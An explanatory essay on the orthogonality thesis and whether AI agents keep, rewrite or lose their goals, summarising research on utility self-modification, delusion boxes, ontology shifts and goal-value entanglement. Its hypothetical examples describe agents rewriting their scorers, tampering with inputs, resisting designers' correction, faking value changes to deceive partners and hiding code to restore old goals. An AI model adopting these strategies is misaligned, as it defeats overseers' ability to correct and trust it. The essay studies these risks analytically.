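Suppose an agent's utility function counts paperclips. The agent can spend the week making 700 of them, or it can take a moment to rewrite its scorer to output a billion whatever happens. After the rewrite, it would have no reason to make clips, so it would make none.

If the agent applies its present function to the world it predicts, rewriting gets 0, because that world contains no clips. The report of a billion would just be a fact about the future contents of a memory chip. But if the agent picks whichever action will lead its scorer to report the highest number, rewriting wins by a billion to 700. Let U be the agent's present function and U_a the function it would have after taking action a. The two ways of choosing are

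present function: Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

later function: Σ P(o | a) × U_a(o).

They give the same answer whenever no action can change the function, so the usual formula has no need to distinguish them.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its designer wants it to look for good moves, but it discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. If the agent judges actions by the utility function it will have later, it types the command, and then it only has to stop anyone from restoring the old function.

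Judging by a later function can also be sensible. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argues that reinforcement learning can define only agents that try to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want from them. Dewey instead describes an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and changes its estimate as it gathers evidence. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this proposal with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at home or at work.

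Suppose the drone gives equal weight to two functions, one that scores 1 for delivery to the home and one that scores 1 for delivery to the workplace. Asking where the customer is subtracts 0.1 from the score. A delivery to either place is worth 0.5 under the drone's present mixture of functions, and asking first lowers that to 0.4, so asking seems not worthwhile. But asking first is worth 0.9 under the function the drone will have after hearing the answer. Dewey's agent scores each possible future by the functions it would consider likely in that future, so it asks.

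This differs from the chess agent's trick because Dewey's agent follows a rule, set in advance, about which observations should change its estimate. The agent learns nothing about what people want by typing a command into a buggy interface, so a sensible rule would give that no weight. Designers could also get the right behaviour from a fixed function that scores 1 if the sandwich reaches the customer, wherever the customer is. Guessing would then be worth 0.5 and asking 0.9, so the agent would ask.

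### Tampering with the evidence

An agent can also change the information its scorer receives without changing the scorer. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, criticise the usual theoretical models for placing agents "outside" their environment. They add a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others before they reach it. They then consider what four kinds of agent, all based on AIXI, would do with the box.

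| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a certain description | Sends itself observations that meet it |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Sends itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible accounts of its environment | Avoids relying on it, since invented observations reveal little |

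Ring and Orseau calculate how confident the reinforcement-learning agent can become that the box exists before it starts using it. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, it will do so by the time it is about 67% sure. An agent that already expects 0.9 has less to gain and might wait until it is about 91% sure.

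None of these agents edits its utility function. The goal-seeking agent has a goal about its observations, so false observations satisfy it as well as true ones do, just as a picture of paperclips would satisfy an AIXI agent that gets its reward from a camera. The example shows that designers can easily write the wrong function, but it gives no reason to think that an intelligent agent would abandon a function about the world.

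Miller and colleagues interpret tampering with a scorer in a similar way. They imagine an agent with an internal "utilometer" that measures its progress towards some goal X. If the agent changes the reading directly, they say, people were mistaken about its goal. In their view, the agent wanted a high reading all along and pursued X only until it found an easier way to get one.

This interpretation could explain away anything, much as one can fit a utility function to a twitching robot. It is informative only if we have evidence, apart from the tampering itself, of what the agent was pursuing. For instance, the agent's program might show whether it compares predicted clips or predicted readings.

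### Why agents might protect their goals

Yudkowsky usually defends stable goals with a story about Mohandas Gandhi. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to die, and he can foresee that people will die if he takes it, so he refuses. Telling him that he would be delighted with the murders afterwards would make no difference, because he is judging the pill by what he wants now.

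Bostrom makes the same argument about agents in general. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom thinks protecting final goals is in a sense more basic than survival for software agents. If a paperclip maximiser could make a perfect copy of itself on a better computer, it might have little reason to protect the original, since the copy would go on making paperclips.

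Everitt and colleagues examine when this argument holds. In their model, each action both affects the world and sets the utility function or policy the agent will have at the next step. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each situation. They define three types of agent, which would treat the earlier choice about 700 clips as follows.

| Type | Function used to judge the future | Who it expects to act after a rewrite | Value of making clips | Value of rewriting |
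|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference here | 700 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Itself, unchanged | 700 | 700 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The rewritten agent | 700 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for such an agent, no policy can score higher than one that switches to a utility function giving every situation the top score. For example, if the maximum is 1 per step and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 10, and the rewritten function guarantees 10. They consider this type of agent the most dangerous because, in the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep enjoying its score.

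The ignorant agent has the right goal but doesn't realise that rewriting that goal will affect what it does. It expects to spend the week making clips either way, so it is indifferent to the rewrite and might destroy its own goal by accident. Only the realistic agent behaves as Bostrom expects, because it judges the rewrite by its present utility function and foresees that the rewritten agent would make no clips.

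The main theorem says that a realistic agent's changes to itself are harmless by its original standard. Let Q(h, a) be the total utility, under the agent's original function, that it can expect from taking action a after a history h. Let π₁ be its original policy and π_t the policy it has at step t. If π₁ is optimal for a realistic agent, then in every situation the agent actually reaches,

Q(h, π_t(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h)).

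However the agent has modified itself, it acts as well as the original would have. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

The proof supposes that an agent choosing optimally takes a good action but also chooses a successor that would later act badly by the original function. The agent could have taken the same action in the world and kept its old policy, which would have had a higher expected value, so its choice was not optimal. Bill Hibbard had proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only if this strictly increases expected value. The later theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

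Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent optimises perfectly and knows exactly what each change to itself would do. They also assume that nobody else can change the agent, and that its environment responds only to its actions, never directly to its program or utility function. They leave out tampering with inputs. A realistic chess agent would not replace its own utility function, but it might hack the chessboard program to receive rewards for games it had not won.

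Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the harmlessness result fails for agents with limited rationality. Small mistakes could add up if each version of an agent designs the next. If each of 100 successive versions made 1% fewer clips than the one before, the last would make about 37% as many as the original, or 256 instead of 700. They also point out that an agent can change itself without touching its code, for example by influencing its operator, so it might not recognise every change in advance.

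The theorem therefore supports the argument about Gandhi but doesn't show that real systems resemble him. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents score well on their original utility function, since they are designed to maximise it. The useful result is the contrast with the other two types, which shows that a capable agent can fail to protect its goal because of how it evaluates the future.

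Protecting a goal can also be bad for everyone else. If the designers got the original function wrong and wanted to correct it, a realistic agent would resist. If they planned for its function to change as it learned, as in Dewey's proposal, the agent might turn itself into one that could no longer learn. For example, a realistic drone would not ask where the customer is, because under its present mixture of functions, asking has a downside and no benefit.

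### When changing a goal serves the goal

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. One is social signalling, where others can see the agent's goals and treat it accordingly. For example, an agent might adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments so that others will make deals with it. In another, other agents have preferences about the agent's goals, and it may want to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.

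An agent may also have preferences about its own goals, such as a wish to become someone motivated by compassion. And storing a goal can cost more than it is worth. Suppose part of a maximiser's function matters only in an event with a probability of one in a million, when it would save 1,000 clips. It is worth 0.001 clips on average, so if storing it uses resources that would make one clip, the agent should delete it. (Bostrom adds in a footnote that an agent might restate its goal to fit a new ontology.)

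Humans often seem less protective of their goals than Gandhi is in the story. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child expecting to come to love it for its own sake, though they may not particularly like children yet. He suggests they may already want to become people who care about someone in that way, or want experiences that require such a change. The decision could then fit their present goals, though this is hard to tell from outside.

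Miller and colleagues develop the social exceptions into an argument against strong orthogonality, which they define as covering every environment. Suppose the paperclip maximiser can make 700 clips alone. A supplier offers it enough wire for another 300 if it will then spend time making staples for the supplier, which would reduce its output by 100 clips. Trading would give it 700 + 300 − 100 = 900 clips.

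But once the wire arrived, the maximiser would do better to break its promise and make 1,000 clips. The supplier, which can inspect the maximiser's utility function, foresees this and trades only with agents that value keeping promises. The maximiser could add a penalty of 500 for breaking a promise. Its new function would give 900 for keeping this promise and 1,000 − 500 = 500 for breaking it, so the supplier would agree to trade. By the original function, making the change is worth 900 clips and not making it is worth 700. A realistic agent should therefore make the change.

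This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the environment never responds directly to the agent's utility function, and the supplier does. Miller and colleagues therefore say that an agent will usually change its function only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe the function.

The maximiser would do even better if it could fake the change. It would get 1,000 clips if the supplier believed it, and 700 if the supplier caught it and refused to trade. Faking therefore yields more clips on average than the honest change when the chance of getting caught is below one in three. Miller and colleagues expect agents to look hard for evidence that a rival's apparent change of values is real. They also imagine an agent that really changes but first hides a virus near its code to restore the old function later. Its new self would then want to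 find and remove the virus.

Promise-keeping is only one of their examples. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that can't bear to receive less than $80 may well get $80, but two such agents would both get nothing. An agent might make itself hate giving in to blackmail so that blackmailers leave it alone. A paperclip maximiser that expected enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, so that enemies trying to hurt it would make green paperclips and serve its original goal.

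Honesty doesn't always help an agent either. An agent might have to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the fields if they can't tell. An agent that couldn't lie would announce that its castle was strong whenever it was, so attackers would know from its silence that the castle was weak. If destruction loses the agent 1,000 clips and a raid loses it 200, an honest agent loses 500 on average, while a known liar loses 200. If a raid lost it 600 clips, the honest agent would do better. The best utility function for an agent to adopt therefore depends on the agents it expects to meet.

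### Could the agent change its behaviour instead?

A referee of the paper by Miller and colleagues objected that an agent never needs to change its utility function to get these benefits. If keeping promises leads to more clips, the maximiser could apparently just keep promises and go on wanting clips. The referee suspected Miller and colleagues of confusing the agent's utility function with its behaviour. The reviews were published with the final version of the paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*.

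Miller and colleagues answered with an example in which a villain can scan an agent's utility function and will destroy everything the agent values unless it changes that function. Changing only its behaviour would not satisfy the villain, so the agent scores best on its old function by replacing it. The referee accepted that the example seemed to work but doubted that it showed anything general.

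Another referee pointed to updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the plan it would have done best to commit to in advance, even if breaking it later looks better. Such an agent would still want only paperclips, but it would make the staples because being an agent that makes them leads to 900 clips. The referee thought agents might prefer adopting this theory to changing their goals, which could undermine the whole argument. Miller and colleagues left the theory out of the paper.

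Whether the objection works depends on what the other party wants. A supplier who only wants staples should be satisfied with an updateless maximiser if the supplier can verify how it makes decisions. The villain with the scanner would not be satisfied, because the villain demands a different goal. Cases like the villain's are probably less common, so updateless agents would have fewer reasons to change their goals, though they would still have some.

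Agents that change their goals also risk losing their original goals in stages. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each agreeing to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and that threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, even though each change was an improvement according to the utility function it had at the time.

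The agent could have guarded against this when it joined the alliance by adding a severe penalty for any later change that was worse under its original utility function. But it might have to negotiate over the penalty too, since allies will distrust an agent whose earlier goals still have too much influence over its present ones.

### Goals about the agent's own machinery

Armstrong excluded goals that refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence from the orthogonality thesis. *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer lsusr, argues that this exception covers every powerful agent with goals about the physical world. Such an agent is an important part of the world, so its world model has to include the agent itself. Lsusr divides the agent into a world model, a value function and a search for good actions. The essay argues that the search could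 corrupt the world model unless the value function included something like "don't break the world model". If this is right, no such agent could value only paperclips.

One commenter replied that the agent can protect its world model as an instrumental goal. Suppose an accurate model lets a maximiser make 700 clips and a corrupted one only 50. A utility function that counts clips then scores keeping the accurate model 650 higher, even though it has no term for models. The commenter admitted that the agent needs a reasonably good model to begin with, or it couldn't work out that accuracy helps.

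Lsusr also worries that the world model could mislead the search to make its own predictions come true. Another commenter replied that a world model could do this only if it contained a second planner, with its own goal, to work out which false predictions would be effective. The agent would then be two agents combined. Such a design is possible, but an agent can have a goal about the world without it.

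The essay blurs the difference between having a model of oneself and caring about oneself. A paperclip maximiser has to know that it exists and that its computer contains steel. If it had finished all its other work and the steel would make five more clips, its utility function would give a higher score to having a machine melt down the computer, including the part that calculates the score. Until then, it would protect that part only because doing so led to more clips.

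Some goals refer to the agent's own machinery. A commenter on lsusr's essay compares the goal of making paperclips with the goal of making as many as possible "as counted by my paperclip-counting-machinery". A weak agent with the second goal might make real paperclips because it could find no other way to raise the count. A stronger one might trick the counter. The commenter argues that this is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, because both agents pursue the same goal and the stronger one achieves it better. But people who had watched only the weak agent could easily have thought its goal was simply to make paperclips.

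Ring and Orseau describe an even more self-centred goal. Their survival agent gets utility 1 for each step at which its code matches the original, and 0 otherwise. This goal is not contradictory, and pursuing it well takes intelligence, because the agent has to understand its environment to avoid threats. So a highly capable agent can have a goal that refers to its own program.

It can also be a disadvantage. Suppose the survival agent comes to believe that a certain action would delete its program for one step before restoring it. Ring and Orseau argue that once it considers this likely enough, it will never try the action again. If the danger later disappeared, the agent would never find out, and it might miss information that would have helped it survive. Other agents can also stop exploring too early, but this one has a special reason to avoid experiments that put its code at risk.

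### Does orthogonality need goals to last?

Strong claims about a paperclip maximiser's distant future assume that its goal will last. The example of the supplier shows that this assumption can fail even if the agent reasons perfectly, and hedonistic and ignorant agents can lose their goals for no good reason. Bostrom's phrase "freely vary" is also open to challenge if taken literally. Miller and colleagues' main objection is that an agent that became intelligent enough to see the advantage of promise-keeping might change its goal as a result.

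Weak orthogonality requires only that, for each tractable goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that pursues it. The maximiser in the example is such an agent when it decides to add the penalty, because it does so to make more paperclips. Even if agents that soon give up their goals don't count, a critic would have to show that every highly intelligent maximiser gives up its goal, and Miller and colleagues agree that one far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to. The scorer being a physical part of the agent doesn't show this either, since an agent's knowledge of arithmetic is also stored in a physical part, and that doesn't mean intelligent agents must lose it.

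The case against strong orthogonality is better, though it depends on circumstances. The proof by Everitt and colleagues never uses the content of the utility function, so under their assumptions an agent can keep paperclips as its goal as easily as human happiness. This is no longer true when trading partners are observant. An agent that had always valued keeping promises would get the supplier's wire without changing its goal, while the plain maximiser has to modify its goal or settle for 700 clips. The maximiser can still plan just as well, but some goals could be hard to keep among rivals who dislike them, and Yudkowsky would count unusual difficulty in keeping a goal against the thesis.

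Competition might also affect which goals become common. Miller and colleagues suggest that if the slightest disadvantage could be fatal, agents might give up almost all their original goals and converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents. This is speculation about agents that nobody has built. A referee objected that the same pressures could push goals apart or keep them changing forever. The referee also noted that when allies average their goals, each goal loses weight in one agent but gains it in another, so total concern for paperclips, for example, might stay roughly the same.

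Even if goals converged in this way, people would still have reason to care about the goal an AI started with. The referee compared the process to a negotiation in which each AI bargains for its original goal. If humanity's only representative were a paperclip maximiser, the final agreement might include many paperclips and nothing for people.

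## Can goals be separated from beliefs and reasoning?

Arguments for orthogonality often describe a mind as having one part that knows about the world and another that holds the goal. If capable minds divide this way, someone could change an agent's goal without changing its knowledge. Several critics reply that knowing and valuing depend on each other, so an agent's goal changes as it learns, or a planner with the wrong values would reason badly.

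Human beings are the obvious example of minds whose goals and beliefs are hard to separate. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), a note from the AI company Conjecture, describes an employee who proposes a tool to a colleague. The colleague asks whether there is a better way to do the job and whether the tool is worth the time. The employee struggles to consider these questions fairly because the idea is their own and they like it. Conjecture suggests that people's beliefs and values are tangled together from the start, and that separating them takes effort and works only for one topic at a time. This differs from the usual view, which treats such bias as noise in a mind whose beliefs and values are otherwise separate.

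Weak orthogonality can still be true despite this, because it is only a claim about which agents are possible, and a possible agent could separate its goals from its beliefs and reasoning more cleanly than a human brain does. The critics have a stronger case if no capable agent can keep its goal separate, or if doing so is much harder for some goals than for others.

### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, rejects both strong orthogonality and its opposite, which she calls the diagonality thesis. According to the diagonality thesis, final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. The image of a diagonal line between intelligence and goals comes from the philosopher Nick Land.

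Taylor's own view, the obliqueness thesis, lies between the two. She holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. She also holds that agents don't generally divide into values unaffected by reasoning and beliefs settled by it, since some parts of a mind are a mixture of both.

Taylor reads strong orthogonality as a claim about the length of an agent's program:

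length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + a constant.

Suppose the program for an intelligent mind takes a million bits and a description of the paperclip goal takes 1,000. The whole agent should take about 1,001,000 bits. Taylor expects many exceptions to this sum, because a goal can reuse parts of the mind. If the mind already has a detailed concept of a paperclip, pointing to that concept might take only 20 bits. A goal that used unfamiliar concepts couldn't be shortened this way. Taylor cares about program length because theorists often treat shorter programs as more probable, as in the definition of AIXI.

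This is a good objection to the likelihood claim, since it gives a reason to expect some pairings of mind and goal more than others. It is a weaker objection to strong orthogonality as Yudkowsky states it, because he rules out only extra difficulty, and the objection implies that some goals are easier to give a mind.

Taylor's main argument is that an agent's values depend partly on its intelligence, which contradicts strong orthogonality. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem describes an agent with consistent preferences between all lotteries, but no realistic agent could work out all those preferences in a complex world. Less intelligent agents will therefore tend to be inconsistent, while money pumps give more intelligent ones a reason to become consistent. She thinks this also casts doubt on weak orthogonality, because an agent with very inconsistent values may be unable to become highly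 intelligent.

Even if the pressure towards consistency is as strong as Taylor thinks, it affects how well an agent's preferences fit together and has no obvious effect on what they are about. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants staples could become consistent in the same way. A weak agent can also have a precise goal but pursue it badly. For example, a simple chess program might score a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, but look only two moves ahead. Its moves may seem inconsistent because it predicts poorly, even though its scoring never changes.

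Taylor is right, however, that describing ideal agents isn't enough to establish orthogonality for realistic ones, because ideal agents need no time or computation to reason. The theorem about general agents by Richens and colleagues is more useful here because it covers agents that sometimes fail.

Taylor argues more briefly against diagonality. Theories of ideal rationality don't specify a utility function or how probable an agent should initially consider claims that no evidence could test, so two ideal agents could differ forever. Taylor also thinks something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, and that people who claim all goals converge should have to justify that claim.

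Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, or almost diagonal, but admits it is unclear what this number measures. One reader guessed 60 degrees. Neither figure comes from a calculation. Even if Taylor is right, her view offers little comfort to people worried about AI, because she doesn't claim that superintelligent systems would have morally good values.

### Trading probability against utility

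Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are interchangeable to some extent. Suppose the paperclip factory from the earlier example makes 1,000 clips if the ground beneath it is firm and none if the ground is soft. The workshop is on another site and makes 600 clips either way.

| Agent | Chance of firm ground | Utility of a clip if the ground is firm | Utility of a clip if it is soft | Factory | Workshop | Choice |
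|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 700 | 600 | Factory |
| B | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 | 0.5 × 840 + 0.5 × 360 = 600 | Factory |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 600 | Workshop |

Agents A and B disagree about how likely the ground is to be firm and about the value of a clip, but these differences cancel out. Multiplying probability by value gives both agents 0.7 for firm ground (0.7 × 1 for A, 0.5 × 1.4 for B) and 0.3 for soft ground (0.3 × 1 for A, 0.5 × 0.6 for B). A and B therefore give every project the same score, and no bet with prizes in paperclips could distinguish them. They would still agree after a survey of the ground, provided they interpreted its results the same way. Agent C has B's beliefs and A's utility function, and chooses differently from both.

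The trick works for any set of possible worlds. We multiply the probabilities of some worlds by a number, divide the utilities in those worlds by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The utility function must be able to depend on the state of the ground, so if we know in advance that the agent cares only about the number of clips, we can rule out B's function.

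Taylor credits the general idea to the researcher Abram Demski. Demski's post on the subject, *Probability is real and value is complex*, and the discussion of it concern a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, but in the Jeffrey-Bolker framework an agent only has to compare events given its current beliefs, which leaves some freedom to trade probability against utility.

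Taylor infers that if intelligence limits what an agent can reasonably believe, it probably limits what the agent can value too. She considers this weaker than her argument about limited intelligence, and it does have a gap. An observer who sees only the agents' choices can't tell A from B, but a programmer could inspect their code and find whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.5. And even if intelligence led every agent to be 70% sure that the ground is firm, the agents could still have different utility functions and want paperclips, staples or healthy patients.

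Taylor adds that one could describe all agents as having the same utility function but different beliefs about what has utility. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would then both want "value" and disagree about which objects contain it. But no observation would change either one's mind. Such a "belief" works as a final goal, so describing agents this way doesn't make their goals depend on intelligence.

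Taylor replies that some beliefs change as an agent thinks, even though evidence can't settle them. Her model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It runs a market in which programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. The prover can neither prove nor disprove some statements, which are called undecidable, and their probabilities can end up almost anywhere. Until then, these probabilities shift as the market makes them more consistent with others. They are partly like values, because reasoning doesn't force everyone to agree on them, but reasoning still changes them, as it does beliefs.

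If an agent represented utility with symbols in the same mathematical language, its judgements about utility would shift in this way too. A designer could avoid that by writing the utility function as fixed code and using the market only to predict outcomes. To choose a plan, the agent might still have to guess whether some undecidable statement was true. But one reader pointed out to Taylor that this guessing would be part of the difficulty of achieving the goal, which strong orthogonality already allows for.

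Taylor has another worry about designs that separate goals from beliefs and reasoning. An agent that searches through huge numbers of programs for good predictions may find one with aims of its own, which then manipulates the agent or takes it over. AI researchers call these programs "optimization daemons". They are a serious obstacle to building a reliable agent, but they threaten an agent that wants human happiness as much as one that wants paperclips. An agent taken over by a daemon would also still have a goal, though not the one its designers chose.

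### Goals in outdated terms

A goal can also lose its meaning when the agent learns more about the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical AI whose designers want it to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The designers know about atoms but not what atoms contain. In the AI's ontology, the set of things it uses to describe the world, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

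Experiments then show that atoms consist of smaller particles. The AI's best theory no longer contains any type-6 objects, so if it applies its utility function literally, every future scores zero. It then has no reason to prefer one plan to another, even though the world contains as many diamonds as before.

Arbital suggests that if an AI could consider only universes with basic atoms, its simplest explanation for its observations would be a giant computer, built from basic atoms, that was simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. An AI that believed in quarks but valued all universes made of quarks equally would do exactly the same, because giving those universes no probability has the same effect as not caring what happens in them. This is an extreme case of the trade between probability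 and utility.

Taylor argues from such cases that intelligence and goals are correlated. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, and the most natural way to state a utility function is in terms of an ontology. She suspects that caring about paperclips is natural at roughly human intelligence but less so for minds that understand the world in very different terms.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate a utility function from an old ontology to a new one. For each state s in the new ontology, the method finds the probability φ(r | s) that it corresponds to each state r in the old one. The new utility is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

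U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r).

To find φ, de Blanc's method uses translations in both directions, chosen so that the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. If a state in the new model is translated into the old one, the result of an action is predicted there, and that result is translated back, the answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should be true starting from the old model, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. A computer program adjusts the translations to reduce the total mismatch, which de Blanc measures with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

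De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. The program found several possible translations, and the best result from ten runs was as follows.

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
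|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, so the agent still wants what it wanted before. The result would be less clear if the agent had originally wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. In the five-cell corridor, cell 4 would then get a utility of 1 and cell 3 about 0.5, although nothing in the original goal implied that cell 3 is half as good as cell 4.

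De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers it as a starting point. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and large models would require too much computation.

Taylor doubts that any method of this kind can be satisfactory. Translation would be easy if better theories only added detail, but physics has sometimes changed the basic picture of what exists and how it is connected. Any translation then has to distort something. A method could choose the translation with the least distortion, but there are many ways to measure distortion, and Taylor thinks choosing between them is more a matter of preference than of rationality.

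Defenders of orthogonality can reply that agents often have a sensible way to reinterpret a goal. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It recommends that, by default, they accept that this motion is what heat is and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters, rather than despair that there is "really" no heat. If something valuable turns out to be made of smaller parts, one should value those parts in that arrangement as one valued the whole. The diamond-making AI could similarly decide that a carbon atom is an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and keep pursuing its goal.

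This still leaves borderline cases. Carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and the original goal doesn't cover neutrons. Arbital compares deciding whether carbon-14 counts to deciding how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some of a person's mental abilities but lack others. Knowing every fact about chimpanzee brains doesn't settle how much to care about them. Consistency also doesn't require an agent to rescue its goal, since people who stopped caring about warmth would be consistent too.

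Taylor gives human examples in which thinking seems to change values. Someone may believe that their survival depends on keeping the same atoms, then learn that identical arrangements of atoms don't differ in any way that matters physically, and stop caring which atoms they have. Taylor finds it hard to describe this as learning new facts while keeping the same values. One could say the person always valued survival and was mistaken about what it involves. But someone else might learn the same physics and still care about their atoms, so we can't tell from the facts alone which description is right.

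Changes of ontology are a minor problem for weak orthogonality. An agent could start with modern physics and a goal that fits it. It could also describe the world at several levels, just as an engineer who knows about quarks thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane. Arbital notes that nobody has worked out formally how an agent should reason with such a description, but engineers manage it in practice.

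The problem is more serious for strong orthogonality, because the difficulty varies with the goal. A goal about the agent's own sensory inputs never needs translating, since those inputs stay the same whatever theory explains them. A goal about diamonds may need translating more than once, and it could be lost each time. This difference doesn't favour benevolent goals. Arbital argues that if people can't solve the problem for diamonds, they probably can't solve it for anything as complicated as human values.

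### Does a richer understanding make a different goal?

In the essay *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*, Villarreal argues that an agent's goal changes whenever its relevant knowledge grows. A central idea of semiotics, the study of signs, is that a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. Villarreal treats a goal as a sign inside the agent. On this view, new knowledge that the agent can use in its plans changes the relations that give the goal its meaning.

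Villarreal describes an AI that learns to find yellow cheese in a computer-game maze. If its designers then put it in a maze where the cheese is white, it may chase other yellow objects instead. A simple agent of this kind knows only the maze, so its goal is something yellow somewhere in its surroundings. A superintelligent one has worked out that the maze is software, and it plans to get yellow cheese by creating another virtual maze that contains some. Villarreal concludes that the superintelligent agent's goal is much more complex, because it understands the cheese as a digital object in a larger world.

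One commenter replied that people can describe both agents' goals from outside in the same words, since both are trying to get the cheese, though the superintelligent agent has a richer conception of it. Villarreal answered that this description has no special authority, because it only expresses the goal through the associations people happen to have.

The commenter's description is more useful for predicting what the agents will do. If someone put yellow cheese in front of both agents, both would take it. If there were no cheese nearby, the superintelligent agent's knowledge would help it think of more ways to get some. Villarreal's example therefore mainly shows a change in means. Another commenter asked in which direction goals should change as intelligence increases. Villarreal couldn't name one, but expected agents with similar intelligence and similar surroundings to have similar goals.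 That is a claim about which goals are likely, so it doesn't contradict weak orthogonality.

Villarreal also argues that learning competes with every other goal. An agent that wants only cheese has no reason to investigate things that seem unrelated to cheese, so it may never discover whether they would help. Villarreal concludes that the only goal perfectly compatible with every level of intelligence is intelligence itself. But learning can be an instrumental goal, as in Yudkowsky's example of a paperclip maximiser that studies electromagnetism. An agent that loved learning for its own sake would also waste time on facts that don't help it make cheese or paperclips.

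In a follow-up essay, *The impossibility of a rational intelligence optimizer*, Villarreal predicts that machines unable to form more complex goals will never be more generally intelligent than humans, and that this limit takes effect "at a pretty basic level". This is hard to reconcile with AI systems' success at proving and disproving mathematical conjectures, unless those systems already have the kind of goals Villarreal thinks they lack.

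### The cost of keeping goals separate

Some critics accept that designers could separate goals from knowledge but think doing so would be inefficient. Beren Millidge's argument in *Orthogonality is expensive* is about orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single AI can switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Millidge distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, which means that people can construct an AI for any goal.

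A system that could switch goals freely would have a separate world model, planner and reward function, and anyone could replace one without changing the others. However, planning from scratch takes a lot of computation, so many AI systems instead learn directly which actions tend to earn reward. Doing much of the computation during training lets them act quickly afterwards, but what they have learned suits one reward function and may be useless for another.

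A system can be even more efficient if it ignores facts that don't affect its reward. A paperclip-making agent, for example, might ignore a clinic's patients. A system ready for any goal would have to learn about patients, weather, music and everything else in advance. Millidge therefore sees full separation of goals from beliefs and reasoning as one end of a range of designs, and expects most systems to give up some flexibility for efficiency.

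Commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and Millidge agreed that a term such as "well-factoredness" might fit the argument better. Inflexible systems can still have very different goals from one another. For example, one company could train a robot that makes only paperclips, and another could train one that makes only staples. Neither robot could easily do the other's job, but both could be efficient, and there is no obvious reason why one would be harder to train. Millidge's argument is therefore compatible even with strong orthogonality.

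It does weaken the argument from replacing the utility function, since it suggests that many efficient systems will have no separate function to replace. It also suggests that a system's abilities may be evidence about its goal. If a robot has detailed knowledge of wire and none of medicine, its goal probably isn't to cure people. This evidence weakens as agents become more general. An agent that could run a whole economy would have knowledge of both wire and medicine, whether its goal was to make paperclips or to cure patients.

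### Values as a guide to what is relevant

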